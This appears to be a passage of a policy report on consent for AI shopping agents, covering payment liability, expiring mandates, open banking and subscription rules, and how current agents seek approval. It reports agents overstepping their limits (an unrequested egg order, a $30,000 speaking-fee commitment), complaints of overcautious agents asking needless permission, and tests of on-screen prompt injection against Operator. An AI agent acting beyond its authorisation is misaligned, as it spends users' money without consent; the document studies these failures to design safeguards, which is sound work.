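| What goes wrong | Did Clara authorise the payment? | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses her card | No | Her bank at first, which may pass the loss to the shop |
| The agent pays €95 for the shoes despite her €79.99 limit | No, if the limit counts as part of her authorisation | Her bank at first, then perhaps whoever failed to check the limit |
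| The shoes never arrive | Yes | The shop |
| The agent books a non-refundable flight with an eight-hour stopover, within her budget | Yes | Clara, unless the agent's provider compensates her |

In the United States, federal law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised payments, typically to $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Card network rules often reduce this liability to zero. The card's issuing bank refunds the customer and can usually recover the money from the shop's side unless the shop proves that the customer authorised the payment. Shops therefore have a strong reason to want signed mandates. In the EU, the new regulation will require banks to refund unauthorised payments by the end of the next business day, unless they have good grounds to suspect fraud or gross negligence.

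The table's entry for the €95 shoes is less certain than it looks. American debit card rules generally treat a payment as authorised if the customer gave her card to someone who then overspent, unless she had already told the bank that he could no longer use it. A bank could argue that Clara likewise gave her agent access to her card, and Davis Wright Tremaine note that courts have not yet applied agency law to autonomous AI systems. Clara would avoid this argument if the wallet had to check her limit before paying, because it should then refuse the €95 payment.

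The flight is harder, because the agent stayed within its limits. Clara authorised it to book, the airline will provide the flight it sold, and the bank paid the right amount to the right company. Refund rules for unauthorised payments therefore don't help her. EU law also gives a refund for some authorised payments, if the customer did not approve an exact amount and the seller took more than the customer could reasonably have expected. That might help Clara if she had set no limit and the agent had paid €900 for a short flight. But once she has signed for "up to €1,000", it is hard to call a €900 charge unexpected, so a generous limit can reduce her protection.

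She also can't count on the retailer's goodwill. Target already treats an agent's choices as the customer's own, according to PYMNTS. In the UK, Downes considers it unclear whether the usual card protections cover purchases made within an AI platform. One of them, Section 75, lets buyers claim against their credit card company for items costing between £100 and £30,000. Even if Section 75 applies to these purchases, it deals with sellers who break their promises, and the airline didn't break any.

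Clara could still turn to the agent's provider. If she had said "no long stopovers" and the agent had ignored it, she would have a fairly good claim under their contract. If she had said nothing about stopovers, she would have to show that a competent agent would have avoided the flight or asked her first. That is hard to prove, and one ticket is rarely worth a lawsuit. For goods such as shoes, the right to withdraw usually limits the loss to the cost of the return, so this gap in protection matters most for flights, hotel rooms and event tickets.

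CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* reports that in April 2026 American Express announced it would protect eligible customers from "charges related to AI agent error" when they shop through specified agents, whose identity it verifies. A card issuer, like a provider, can spread the cost of rare mistakes over many purchases, but if one €50 purchase in a hundred goes wrong, cover costs 50 cents per purchase. Because the offer is limited to specified agents, American Express can drop those that make too many mistakes, which puts pressure on providers that an individual customer could not exert.

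The value of the cover depends on what counts as an error. Shoes in the wrong size should qualify, but the eight-hour stopover might not, because American Express could cite the signed mandate to argue that the agent did everything Clara had asked.

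## Consent that expires: open banking and subscriptions

Clara's mandate for the running shoes expired on Thursday, whether or not her agent had bought anything. A standing mandate to keep a household supplied with coffee has no obvious end date, and the household could forget about it for years. Banks and subscription sellers have long dealt with such permissions, and regulators have made some of them expire.

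### The 90-day rule

Open banking lets a customer give another company access to her bank accounts. A typical example is a budgeting app that collects her transactions from three banks and adds up what she spends. The app can read the accounts but cannot make payments from them.

EU law requires strong customer authentication, the identity check also used for single payments, whenever someone views an account online, even through an app. An app could not update overnight under that rule. PayTechLaw's *Revised regulatory technical standards on strong customer authentication* explains that the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for banks, therefore wrote an exemption in 2016. A bank could skip the check if the app accessed only the balance and recent transactions, but the customer still had to pass it on first use and at least every 90 days after that.

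A customer with three banks therefore had to log in to all three every quarter to keep the app working. Banks could also require logins more often, because the exemption was optional, and they had little reason to help apps that might replace their own. EBA (2021) found that the way some banks applied the exemption was harming the apps. After a consultation that drew 1,278 responses, according to LUXHUB's *Strong customer authentication* (2022), the EBA made the exemption mandatory for access through these apps and extended the interval between logins to 180 days. The European Commission put the change into a regulation of 3 August 2022 (cited in EBA, 2023).

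The United Kingdom kept the 90-day period but moved the duty to ask from the bank to the app. Since 26 March 2022, Linklaters notes, British banks have not had to repeat the check, and the app must instead ask its customers to reconfirm their consent. The app does not need strong authentication for this, according to Vixio's *AISPs Win As FCA Changes SCA Rules*, so one tap can replace three bank logins. According to The Fine Print (2021), a lawyer's blog, the proposal behind the change applied the duty to access that the customer does not actively request, and required an app that gets no confirmation to disconnect. An agent that reorders coffee overnight also acts without a new request from the customer.

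### What the lost customers show

The main figure in the British debate came from a single trade association, which told the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) that apps were losing around 20–40% of their customers at the 90-day mark (Finextra, *FCA boosts open banking by removing 3 month re-authentication requirement*). Other firms complained of "high customer drop-out rates" (Duncan, 2021, *FCA 90-day rule change ‘huge win’ for Open Banking industry*). The industry wanted the rule removed, so its estimate deserves some caution, but even 20% is a large loss for one missed login.

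If 30% of customers left at every 90-day check, 24% would remain after about a year. With a check every 180 days, 49% would remain. The actual loss rate probably falls over time, because the least interested customers leave first.

The 20–40% figure combines two very different kinds of customer. One stopped opening the app in its second week, so the lapse ended access to her bank data that she no longer benefited from. Another relied on the app to warn her before she went overdrawn, missed the request to renew consent, and paid a bank fee. To tell them apart, a regulator would need to know how many had used the app in the month before the lapse and how many reconnected soon after.

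The British change was a sensible response to this uncertainty. It kept the question but removed most of the effort of answering it, so a customer who leaves is more likely to have wanted to. But a customer can also tap "continue" without thinking, which was hard to do when she had to log in to three banks. The company behind the app also writes the question and benefits when she agrees.

### A yearly renewal that never started

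American regulators chose a longer interval. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule under section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank financial reform act. The rule lets a third party collect a customer's bank data for at most a year unless the customer authorises it again. The largest banks were to comply from April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*.

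They did not have to, because a federal court suspended the compliance dates on 29 October 2025 (CFPB, *Personal financial data rights*), after the bureau had begun to reconsider the rule. In December 2025 the bureau planned to issue an interim rule (Orrick, *Joint status report indicates CFPB plans to issue ‘interim’ final Section 1033*, 2025). By August 2026 it had instead sent a new proposal to the White House for review and had not published its contents (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review*, 2026). So there is no evidence yet on how many Americans would let a yearly permission lapse.

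The reconsideration could also affect purchasing agents more directly. PYMNTS's *CFPB Says Data Aggregators Should Pay Fees* reports that the bureau asked who may act as a consumer's "representative" when requesting her data. If the bureau defines the term narrowly, an agent's provider could be barred from reading her account at all, even if she keeps renewing her consent.

### Replaced cards as forced decisions

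Subscriptions offer better evidence, because researchers can see what people do when a service stops renewing automatically. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) examines what happens when subscribers' payment cards expire or get lost. A subscriber with a new card usually has to enter its details to keep the service, so for about a month, doing nothing ends the subscription instead of extending it.

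The study used transactions from a large American card network between August 2017 and December 2021. It covered ten subscription services, including entertainment, security and newspapers, and 635,021 subscriptions whose cards were replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. The share of initial subscribers who remained fell by about 2 percentage points in ordinary months and by 8 points a month around a card replacement. Customers' spending on petrol and groceries returned fully to its earlier level, which suggests that they had not simply moved their spending to another card.

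Einav and colleagues then estimated how long people would stay if they reconsidered every month. In a model where people keep paying because they are inattentive, inertia raised the services' revenue by an average of 87%, with a range of 14% to 230%. For one service, the average subscription lasted 14.2 months, compared with 3.9 months with full attention. In a second model, where people are attentive but find switching a nuisance, the average increase was 120%. Requiring people to decide every six months whether to stay would remove 45% of the extra revenue in the first model and 48% in the second.

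These figures assume that the same people would sign up at the same prices under the new rule. The data also cannot show which model is right, although Einav and colleagues lean towards inattention. This matters because a lapse after a card change helps a subscriber who had forgotten a service she no longer wanted, but slightly harms one who wanted it and couldn't face typing in the new number. About 20% of accounts that stopped paying for at least two months came back within the 25 months of data. That figure includes ordinary cancellations and leaves out people who returned with a different account, but it suggests that most did not miss the service much.

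In *Discussion*, a set of comments on the study, Strulov-Shlain also argues that the right remedy depends on why people don't cancel. A reminder helps someone who forgot, but it does much less for someone who remembers and has to phone a call centre to cancel.

### People who see it coming

A study of card replacements can observe only people who signed up. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, studied the decision to sign up through a field experiment with a large European newspaper. They analysed 1,389,869 readers who reached the paywall between May and August 2018, and followed their subscriptions until April 2020.

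The newspaper randomly assigned each reader a trial offer. The trial lasted two or four weeks, cost nothing or €0.99, and either became a paid subscription automatically or ended unless the reader renewed. A full subscription cost €19.99 a month for the first two months and €34.99 a month after that. Readers had to phone, write or use a contact page to cancel, but could renew after an automatic cancellation with one click.

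Automatic renewal reduced the number of people who subscribed during the trial period by 35%. Over the trial and the following 20 months, the newspaper had 23% fewer subscribers among readers who had seen the automatic renewal offer. Those who accepted it stayed longer at first, so readers who had seen the offer spent more days subscribed for several months, but this advantage disappeared after about a year.

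Many of the subscribers who stayed were not reading the newspaper. In the two weeks after a short €0.99 trial, 49% of automatically renewed subscribers visited the site, compared with 91% of those who had chosen to renew. Miller and colleagues estimate that an inert subscriber who wants to leave has an 85% chance each month of failing to cancel. At the newspaper's prices, such a subscriber who wanted to stop when the trial ended would pay about €175 on average before cancelling.

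In their model, just under half of people are inert, and more than 90% of those know they are. That explains why so many refused the offer. It also means that the people most at risk of forgetting may never have subscribed, so the results from replaced cards may not include them.

This evidence from one newspaper is limited. Fewer than one reader in 200 subscribed, and the comparison of site visits covers only 85 people whose subscriptions renewed automatically and 75 who chose to renew. Readers could also sample free articles before the trial, so they had less to learn from it than someone trying an unfamiliar product. The main analysis leaves out one of the eight offers because of a technical error.

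It is unclear whether an agent's provider would earn more or less if mandates expired. Automatic renewal brought the newspaper about 2.5 cents more per reader, but by month 16 the difference was no longer statistically significant. Expiring mandates might attract cautious people who would otherwise refuse to delegate, but only if those people foresee the risk of forgetting about an agent. They may be less likely to foresee it than newspaper subscribers, because people have far more experience of forgetting newspaper subscriptions than of forgetting purchasing agents.

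### Reminders in the United Kingdom

British law will soon require sellers to send subscribers reminders, but it will not make subscriptions lapse. *‘Subscription traps’ and the DMCC Act* (Withey and Safavi, 2026) reports about 155 million active subscriptions in the country. Consumers spend around £26 billion a year on them, including an estimated £1.6 billion on subscriptions they don't want.

Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, sellers must send a reminder roughly every six months for subscriptions that renew weekly or monthly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New UK Subscription Contracts Regime Ready To Go On 1 January 2027* (2026) adds that they must also send one before a free or discounted period ends, and before a contract renews for a year or more. Lewis Silkin's *Unsubscribe From Confusion?* (2026) explains that the notice must say the seller will take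 a payment unless the customer stops the renewal. A customer who ignores it keeps paying, so the reminder is a kind of objection window rather than renewed consent. Cripps' *Is This The End Of Subscription Traps?* (2026) describes a new 14-day cooling-off period after a trial turns into a paid subscription, which gives those customers a second chance to cancel.

The start date for the new subscription rules moved from spring 2026 to spring 2027 and was then brought forward to January 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Consumer Law Revolution continues* (2026). The draft *The Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* (2026) set the date at 1 January 2027 and cover only contracts made on or after that date. In early December, the regulations still needed Parliament's approval.

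Cripps reports that the government expects the reforms as a whole to save consumers about £400 million a year. That is only a quarter of the estimated spending on unwanted subscriptions, even though the reforms also make cancelling easier. In the American simulation, requiring consumers to decide every six months removed nearly half of the revenue from inertia. The two figures measure different things, but sending a message that people can ignore is probably less effective than stopping the payment unless they renew.

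The rules cover "subscribe and save" deals and recurring deliveries, according to Stephenson Harwood's *New UK Subscription Rules* (2026), so a household with a monthly pod delivery from one shop would get reminders. A household whose agent buys pods from whichever shop is cheapest probably would not, because each order is a separate contract that doesn't renew. If the household pays a monthly fee for the agent, it would get a reminder about the fee but not about the much larger sums the agent spends.

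### How long should a mandate last?

No single interval suits every mandate, because a lapse costs some households much more than others. Let K be the average cost of making a mandate expire once, including the interruption and the risk that a household misses the question and loses something it wanted. Let h be the monthly chance that the household stops wanting the goods, and W the money it then wastes each month. If the mandate expires every T months, an unwanted one runs on for about T/2 months. The total monthly cost is

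K/T + h × W × T/2

and is lowest when T = √(2K/(hW)).

Suppose answering a question takes €0.25 worth of someone's time, 30% of households that still want their coffee pods fail to answer, and running out does €5 worth of harm. K is then €1.75. With a 2% monthly chance that the household stops wanting the coffee and €20 a month at stake, the best interval between questions is about three months. If the agent buys cat food instead and a missed delivery does €100 worth of harm, K rises to €30.25 and the best interval to about a year.

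The formula doesn't account for people noticing unwanted parcels. They notice these sooner than a card payment for a website, so an agent can probably keep buying physical goods for longer before checking back. The formula's 30% also comes from the middle of the open banking estimate, and a one-tap question should lose fewer people than that.

### Expiry by time and expiry by event

An expiry date for consent is easy to program and easy for a court to check. But it applies whether or not a household is still satisfied, just as a payment card expires whether or not its owner still watches the films she pays for. An agent that checks back after an event such as a price jump can ask when the consumer's answer is more likely to have changed.

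Disuse looks particularly promising as a reason to check back. Einav and colleagues suggest requiring active renewal for accounts that have been dormant for a while, although they had no usage data to test this. The newspaper experiment gives a rough idea of who would be asked. If the publisher had asked only subscribers who made no visit in the two weeks after the trial, it would have reached 51% of the automatic renewers and only 9% of those who had chosen to renew. Two weeks is short, and some automatic renewers who stayed away may have been on holiday, but asking everyone would have interrupted ten times as many people who had chosen to renew.

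An agent usually has less information about whether its purchases are used than a newspaper publisher has about its subscriptions. A coffee machine can count the cups it makes, but an agent that orders shampoo sees only its own orders, not the unopened bottles at home. It could ask for access to a camera or smart shelf, but many households would reasonably find that worse than over-ordering. Less intrusive signals include the person returning two orders in a row or buying the same product elsewhere.

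| Event | Can the agent detect it? | What it should ask about |
|---|---|---|
| The price jumps | Yes, before it orders | The product concerned |
| The household stops using the goods | Only with data from an appliance, or indirectly from returns | The product and the quantity |
| Someone joins or leaves the household | Rarely, unless a person says so | The whole mandate |
| The agent switches to an unfamiliar seller | Yes | The seller, if the household cares |

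Price is the simplest of these triggers. The agent should compare each price with the last one a person confirmed, rather than with the price of the previous order. If pods cost €20 and rise by 4% a month, no order is 10% more expensive than the one before it, yet after a year the household pays €32. The British rules already include one price trigger, since they require a reminder when a discount ends, regardless of the six-month cycle.

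A new household member is often the most important change and the hardest for an agent to detect. If a partner with a nut allergy moves in, any standing order for muesli may become a mistake, but prices and quantities stay the same, so nothing in the agent's records changes. The agent could guess from messages or a shared calendar, but the household may not want it to look. An expiry date is a useful backstop because it doesn't depend on what the agent can detect. A reasonable design would ask promptly after a detectable event and otherwise once or twice a year, counting from the last time the person reviewed the mandate for any reason. Article 26 of the EU proposal calls for a choice on first use, and an expiry date would bring the household back to that choice.

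### When no answer comes

| Permission | When it comes up | Who asks | If the customer does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU open banking | Every 180 days, formerly 90 | The bank | Access stops |
| UK open banking | Every 90 days | The app | Access stops |
| US section 1033, not in force | Every year | The app | Access stops |
| Newspaper trial with automatic cancellation | After two or four weeks | The publisher | The subscription ends |
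| UK subscriptions from January 2027 | About every six months, and when a discount ends | The seller | The subscription continues |

The earlier rule for a silent consumer, which weighs the cost of an unwanted purchase against that of a missed one, applies here too. An unwanted month of the newspaper wastes €34.99, while restoring a lapsed subscription takes one click, a inconvenience assumed here to be worth €1. Letting the subscription lapse is therefore better if the chance that she has lost interest exceeds about 3%. For cat food, an unwanted purchase costs €20 and a missed one €100, so the agent should keep buying unless that chance is above 83%.

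A mandate need not lapse abruptly, either. If it runs out while Clara is in hospital, the agent could order cat food once more at the last confirmed price, stop buying everything else, and try a second way of reaching her. If she had instead abandoned the mandate, she would lose the price of one bag. She could also name a neighbour in advance who may answer for her.

### Where the comparison breaks down

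The 20–40% figure for budgeting apps measures how many people fail to answer, but it is little indication of how much harm this causes. A budgeting app doesn't spend users' money while it has access, and losing access doesn't leave them without household supplies. A purchasing agent can cause harm both by buying things nobody wants and by failing to buy things somebody needs.

A subscription also usually covers one service, while a mandate may cover the whole weekly shop. If the whole mandate lapses at once, Clara has to renew everything or lose everything, and she will probably renew. An agent can do better by listing the items separately, starting with those she has returned or complained about. The list should still be short, because approval fatigue will lead her to approve forty items all at once.

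People do not notice every lapsed subscription. Miller and colleagues assume that a reader who wants the newspaper will go to its website and see the offer to renew. A household will also notice when it runs out of coffee. But people rarely check a water filter or the batteries in a smoke alarm, so a lapse in those orders could go unnoticed for years. The agent should keep reminding the household about such goods after it stops buying them.

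An agent's provider may also have less to gain than a subscription seller when consumers don't review their consent. The seller always earns when customers don't get around to cancelling, whereas the provider earns from unwanted orders mainly if it takes commissions. If it does, it would be better for consumers to renew the mandate on a screen the provider doesn't control, like the trusted surface in AP2.

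An agent that reads Clara's email could also find and cancel subscriptions she no longer wants, a service that Einav and colleagues note some companies already sell. When the gym sends its six-monthly reminder, the agent could point out that she last went in February. But the reminder about the agent's own fee will arrive in the same inbox, and if the agent files it away with routine messages, its subscription will renew without Clara having decided to keep it.

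## What shopping agents ask today, and how people answer

Article 26 may take years to become law, and until then the companies that sell purchasing agents largely decide when the agents ask the consumer. OpenAI set out its approach early, when it released Operator in January 2025. Operator could order groceries or buy event tickets by using a web browser much as a person does, looking at the screen and moving a cursor.

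### Operator asked at the last step

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), which describes the agent's tests and safeguards, sorts actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. It gives buying the wrong shoes as an example of a mistake worth preventing. Operator therefore had to ask before completing a purchase, sending an email, or deleting a calendar entry. OpenAI barred it from trading shares and had it refuse banking transactions.

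OpenAI's instructions to the model were more specific. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* reproduces a copy that another researcher obtained. Operator had to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, but not before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart. A household whose agent had misread the model of its coffee machine would therefore have its first chance to catch the mistake at checkout, and might miss it even then. Most of Weitekamp's participants preferred checks along the way.

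OpenAI first tested the model without safeguards, on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users. The model made 13 troublesome errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes, but the other five were harder to undo or possibly severe. They included an email to the wrong person, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food delivery. In a separate test of 607 tasks involving risky actions, the version with safeguards asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. OpenAI said confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

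That last figure is better understood as what confirmation can achieve when people read every question. If Operator asks in 92% of the cases where it should, a 90% reduction requires people to catch about 98% of the errors it shows them. With the 50% catch rate from the first section's example, the reduction would be 46%, and with the 5% assumed for a tired user, it would be less than 5%.

The remaining 8% is a different problem, because even an attentive user cannot answer a question the agent never asks. In May 2025 OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model with extra training on when to confirm and when to refuse, but the announcement gave no new test figures (OpenAI, 2025). Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, also asked before consequential actions, but AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* reports that the agent could in some cases carry on if the user didn't answer a request for feedback.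 That would be a poor rule for questions about payment, though it is harmless for minor ones such as which recipe site to try first.

### What Muse and dots ask

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026 and brought it to the United Kingdom in November. Muse needs the user's approval for every purchase, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026). For other tasks, the user can let Muse act without asking and choose how long the permission lasts, which is a form of renewed consent. A separate security agent checks what Muse is about to do against the permissions the user has granted.

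OpenAI's dots, which came out three weeks after Muse, are agents that keep working between conversations. They come with rules on when to act and when to ask, and users can add their own, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. They always need explicit consent to change a password or permanently delete data, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*. Infobae's *Cuál es la diferencia entre los asistentes ChatGPT, IA Dots de OpenAI* (2026) describes a demonstration in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blocked purchases above a set amount.

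On 13 November OpenAI added ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot pay with a stored card. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the user must approve each purchase with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* reports that the user can first review the items and the total cost. A bank's approval request doesn't have to show that much.

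A dot can also pay with a card that the user has saved on a shop's website. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* says these purchases need approval too, but still recommends a written rule against spending without asking, whatever the payment method. The advice is sensible because a saved card lacks the protection of Wallet, where a payment cannot go through without the fingerprint. The shop already has the card details, so the protection depends on the dot and OpenAI's other safeguards recognising that a click will spend money.

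With Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature, a customer asks Amazon to buy something from another company's website, then confirms the address, taxes, shipping fees and payment method on an Amazon checkout page, according to CBS News' *You can now buy things through ChatGPT with new "Checkout" tool*. Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, can track a product on Amazon, alert the customer when it reaches a chosen price and complete the purchase, CBS News reported in 2026.

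| Product | When the user agrees to a purchase | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | Before each purchase | For other tasks, whether Muse asks and how long a permission lasts |
| Dots with ChatGPT Wallet | Before each purchase, with a face or fingerprint check | Extra rules, such as a ban on purchases above a set amount |
| Dots with a card saved at a shop | Before each purchase | The same extra rules |
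| Amazon's Buy for Me | Before each purchase, on a checkout page | Delivery and payment details |
| Amazon's Rufus, buying at a set price | When choosing the price | The price |

Rufus comes closest to full delegation, but its mandate is narrow. The customer has already chosen the product, the marketplace and the price, much as Clara did with her running shoes, so the agent can get little wrong beyond buying something the customer no longer wants. In the EU, the order-button rule could still be a problem, as it was for the Dash Button.

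For purchases, Muse and Wallet currently offer only the first of Article 26's three settings, confirmation every time. Altman's spending limit doesn't add the second, because it blocks purchases above the limit and still requires approval for those below it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance by setting spending limits or conditions for particular products. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) had already described plans to let users cap spending, restrict merchants and decide when an agent needs approval.

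How OpenAI earns money from these purchases may then matter more. OpenAI charged merchants a small fee on sales completed through its earlier Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside a chat. It has taken no cut of Wallet purchases so far, but Engadget expects that to change. While users approve every order, the main effect of a fee would be an extra line on the approval screen under Article 26. Once users can approve purchases in advance, the same fee could raise the earlier questions again.

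### A dozen eggs

The best-known failure of a confirmation rule is the $31.43 egg purchase that Desai and Riedl mention. Within weeks of the release of OpenAI's Operator, a Washington Post reporter asked it only to compare grocery prices, but it placed a delivery order. The *Operator* entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates the incident to 7 February 2025. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguard had failed and promised to improve it.

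Confirmation was the right form of check-back for this purchase, and Operator was supposed to request it. But whether it did so depended on the same model that misinterpreted the task. A payment system that requires a fingerprint for each purchase would have stopped the order regardless of how the model interpreted the task.

Other forms would have done worse. A $40 threshold would not have stopped the egg purchase. An objection window might have worked if the grocer had not yet packed the order, but Operator could have failed to send the notice too, if that had been its job. The purchase would not have triggered a $250 bank alert like the one in Desai and Riedl's phonograph example.

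Hostile websites are another reason to put the check outside the model. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 scenarios in which on-screen text was designed to redirect it. The final model was still susceptible in 23% of them, compared with 62% without safeguards. OpenAI judged only one of the remaining cases truly concerning, and a separate monitor caught it. Still, a website that can trick an agent into making a purchase can probably also trick it into not asking the consumer first.

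To compare prices, though, the agent didn't need the power to buy. When dots do research unprompted, OpenAI now limits them to tools that can read but cannot send messages, change content or control the browser. Under that restriction, Operator could not have spent the reporter's $31.43, even if it had completely misunderstood his request. This protection doesn't depend on users answering questions, so approval fatigue cannot weaken it.

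### A speaking slot in Davos

Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco technology startup, told an AI agent to find him an opportunity to speak at the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. The agent secured a slot for $30,000, which he couldn't afford, according to CBS News, which cites the New York Times.

The agent ran on Tasklet, a service that automates routine tasks for businesses. Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions. Someone might, for example, tell an agent in one sentence to get a slot at any cost and in another to be careful with money. A human assistant would probably recognise "at any cost" as a figure of speech, or call to make sure.

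Almost any question about money would have caught this mistake. If the agent had asked for a budget at the start, Heyneman could have ruled out the fee before the agent contacted anyone. Conditional confirmation with a limit of $1,000, or even $20,000, would also have caught it. Under the first section's rule, a 1% chance of being wrong about $30,000 justifies far more than a minute of someone's time. An objection window would have been riskier, since one missed message could have cost him the full fee.

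A household that wants protection from both failures needs a spending limit and a clear boundary between looking and buying. A $1,000 threshold would cover the Davos fee but not the eggs. Allowing the agent to buy only when told to get something would prevent the egg purchase, but perhaps not the Davos booking, because Heyneman had asked for a slot.

The Davos case also shows why a fingerprint at the payment stage isn't always enough. An agent can agree to a price by email long before anyone asks for a card. If the organiser may reasonably rely on the email, refusing the payment later doesn't cancel the debt. Muse asks before it sends an email, which would help, but users can switch off questions for tasks other than purchases. An email that accepts a $30,000 fee should count as a purchase, though Meta's announcement doesn't explain whether it does. Tom's Guide suggests a rule that covers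 this gap by forbidding dots to make commitments on the user's behalf without asking.

Although Lee sells shopping agents, he advised against using them for shopping "yet" and called them hard to trust. He said this in an April 2026 interview, before Muse, dots and Wallet existed. These newer products address part of his concern, because the model no longer has to see the password or card number. They help less when an agent misunderstands the task and presents its mistake for approval.

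### Would people hand over their money?

Surveys on AI shopping seem to contradict each other, mainly because they ask about different things. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reported just after the launch of Muse that most consumers don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money. *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a finding from PYMNTS's own research arm that 62% of American consumers expect to shop with AI agents at least occasionally within two years. PYMNTS's chief executive, Karen Webster, interprets that figure cautiously. She thinks people are tired of searching through sponsored links, but compares letting an agent make the final choice to giving a parking valet the keys to your house.

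People can hold both views. Someone may want an agent to find a vacuum cleaner and still want to approve the order, which is how Muse and Wallet work now. Usage figures also need careful reading. In data from the market research firm Statista, about a quarter of Americans aged 18 to 39 said they had tried AI to research products or shop. That figure doesn't separate people who once asked a chatbot about headphones from people whose agents buy their groceries.

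The Indian Express reports that Muse has more than 10 million users, yet the delivery and ride companies DoorDash and Uber have seen relatively few orders from AI agents. Distrust is one possible reason. Many users may also have wanted Muse for help with email and never thought of ordering dinner through it. Some large retailers also block agents from their sites. Order counts alone can't show how much each of these factors matters.

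People may also be reluctant to delegate because of what they know about themselves, as seems to have been the case for the newspaper readers who refused automatic renewal. A shopper may doubt that she would bother to check what an agent buys. A reliable approval step might remove that doubt, but a better agent would not fully remove it.

### Complaints about too many questions

People who use agents have complained about the questions almost from the start. Futurism's *OpenAI's New AI Agent Takes One Hour to Order Food* reports that Operator sometimes asked users for help with tasks it should have managed alone. The article objects that an agent can't do much while the user is away if it needs them present before each important step. But Isa Fulford, who led research on ChatGPT agent, found it easier to have the agent order cupcakes than to do it herself, even though it took almost an hour,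 because she hadn't wanted to do it.

Alexander Embiricos, a product head at OpenAI, said in October 2026 that users had made the same complaint about dots, whose very conservative initial settings made it constantly ask for permission. Infobae's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026) reports that he promised to adjust them. On 2 December OpenAI announced that dots had become less likely to ask for permission a user had already given, but still checked before important actions.

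An agent that relies on an earlier permission has to judge what that permission covered. Suppose Clara approves an order of cat food on Monday. On Thursday her agent finds that she is running out of cat litter, which the same shop sells. Her approval might show that she trusts the shop, that she wants the agent to buy what the cat needs, or only that she wanted one bag of food. OpenAI tested dots in situations where a user's authorisation changes as the work goes on. Mint's *OpenAI’s Dots can act on your behalf* reports that the company found some moderate violations of scope but no severe ones, and saw room to improve how dots seek confirmation.

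Meta's stated rule is stricter. Each approval covers only what the user approved, so Clara would get a separate question about the litter. That seems right for purchases, because ordinary code can check for "the same product, from the same shop, at the same price or less" without guessing what she meant. An agent could use this test to skip repeat questions about cat food and still ask about the litter.

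Complaints show that questions annoy people, but they are weak evidence of approval fatigue, because a user who complains has at least noticed the question. A user who taps "yes" each time without looking may not mind the constant requests, so a provider that relies on complaints will miss her.

### What approval records can show

The obvious way to look for fatigue is to count how often people approve an agent's requests. Much of that evidence will come from outside shopping, because few people have yet bought much through an agent. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and its office counterpart, ChatGPT Work, together had more than 35 million weekly users by late September 2026.

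But approval rates are hard to interpret. Suppose 2% of an agent's proposals are wrong. A user who catches every error approves 98% of the proposals, one who catches half approves 99%, and one who never reads them approves 100%. A user with a 99% approval rate may therefore seem to trust the agent blindly while catching half of its errors.

Changes in approval rates as users gain experience are also hard to interpret. If the agent learns a user's habits and its error rate falls from 5% to 1%, her approval rate should rise from 95% to 99% even if she stays just as attentive. She may also turn the questions off because she decides a reliable agent no longer needs to ask. That could be fatigue, but it is also the right choice under the first section's rule when mistakes become rare.

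Coding also differs from shopping in ways that affect the answer. A programmer can usually test an agent's change and undo it if it fails, so approving it too quickly often does little harm. A shopper can return shoes but not a non-refundable hotel room. Programmers also have the training to judge what they approve, whereas Clara may know nothing about vacuum cleaners. But a coding agent may ask for permission many times in an hour and a household's shopping agent only a few times a week, so fatigue could be worse in coding.

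Data from coding could therefore help show whether people read more carefully when an agent asks less often, but it would be a poor guide to the share of shopping errors they miss. To measure that, a provider could recruit volunteers, put a wrong item into a small, known fraction of the baskets it shows them, and count how many of these errors they notice. The provider would correct each basket before ordering. It could then estimate d, the share of errors people catch, which it cannot do from approval rates alone.

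### Ten questions or a hundred

Approval fatigue may show that confirmation doesn't work when agents ask about everything, rather than that it doesn't work at all, which is the usual conclusion. Suppose a household's agent makes 100 purchases a year. Ninety are groceries, where a mistake costs €15, and ten are larger purchases, where a mistake costs €200. As before, 2% of purchases are wrong and each question takes €0.25 worth of time.

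If the agent asks only about the ten larger purchases and the household catches half of the errors, the questions prevent an average of €20 in losses a year and cost €2.50. If it asks about all 100 purchases and the household, worn down by questions about groceries, catches only 10% of the errors, the questions prevent €6.70 in losses, about a third as much, and cost €25.

The 10% catch rate is an assumption, but even if fatigue were fairly mild, asking only about the ten larger purchases would still be better. Asking about everything would prevent more losses if the household still caught more than about 30% of errors. To justify the extra time, though, the household would have to catch more than 63%, which is more than it catches with only ten questions.

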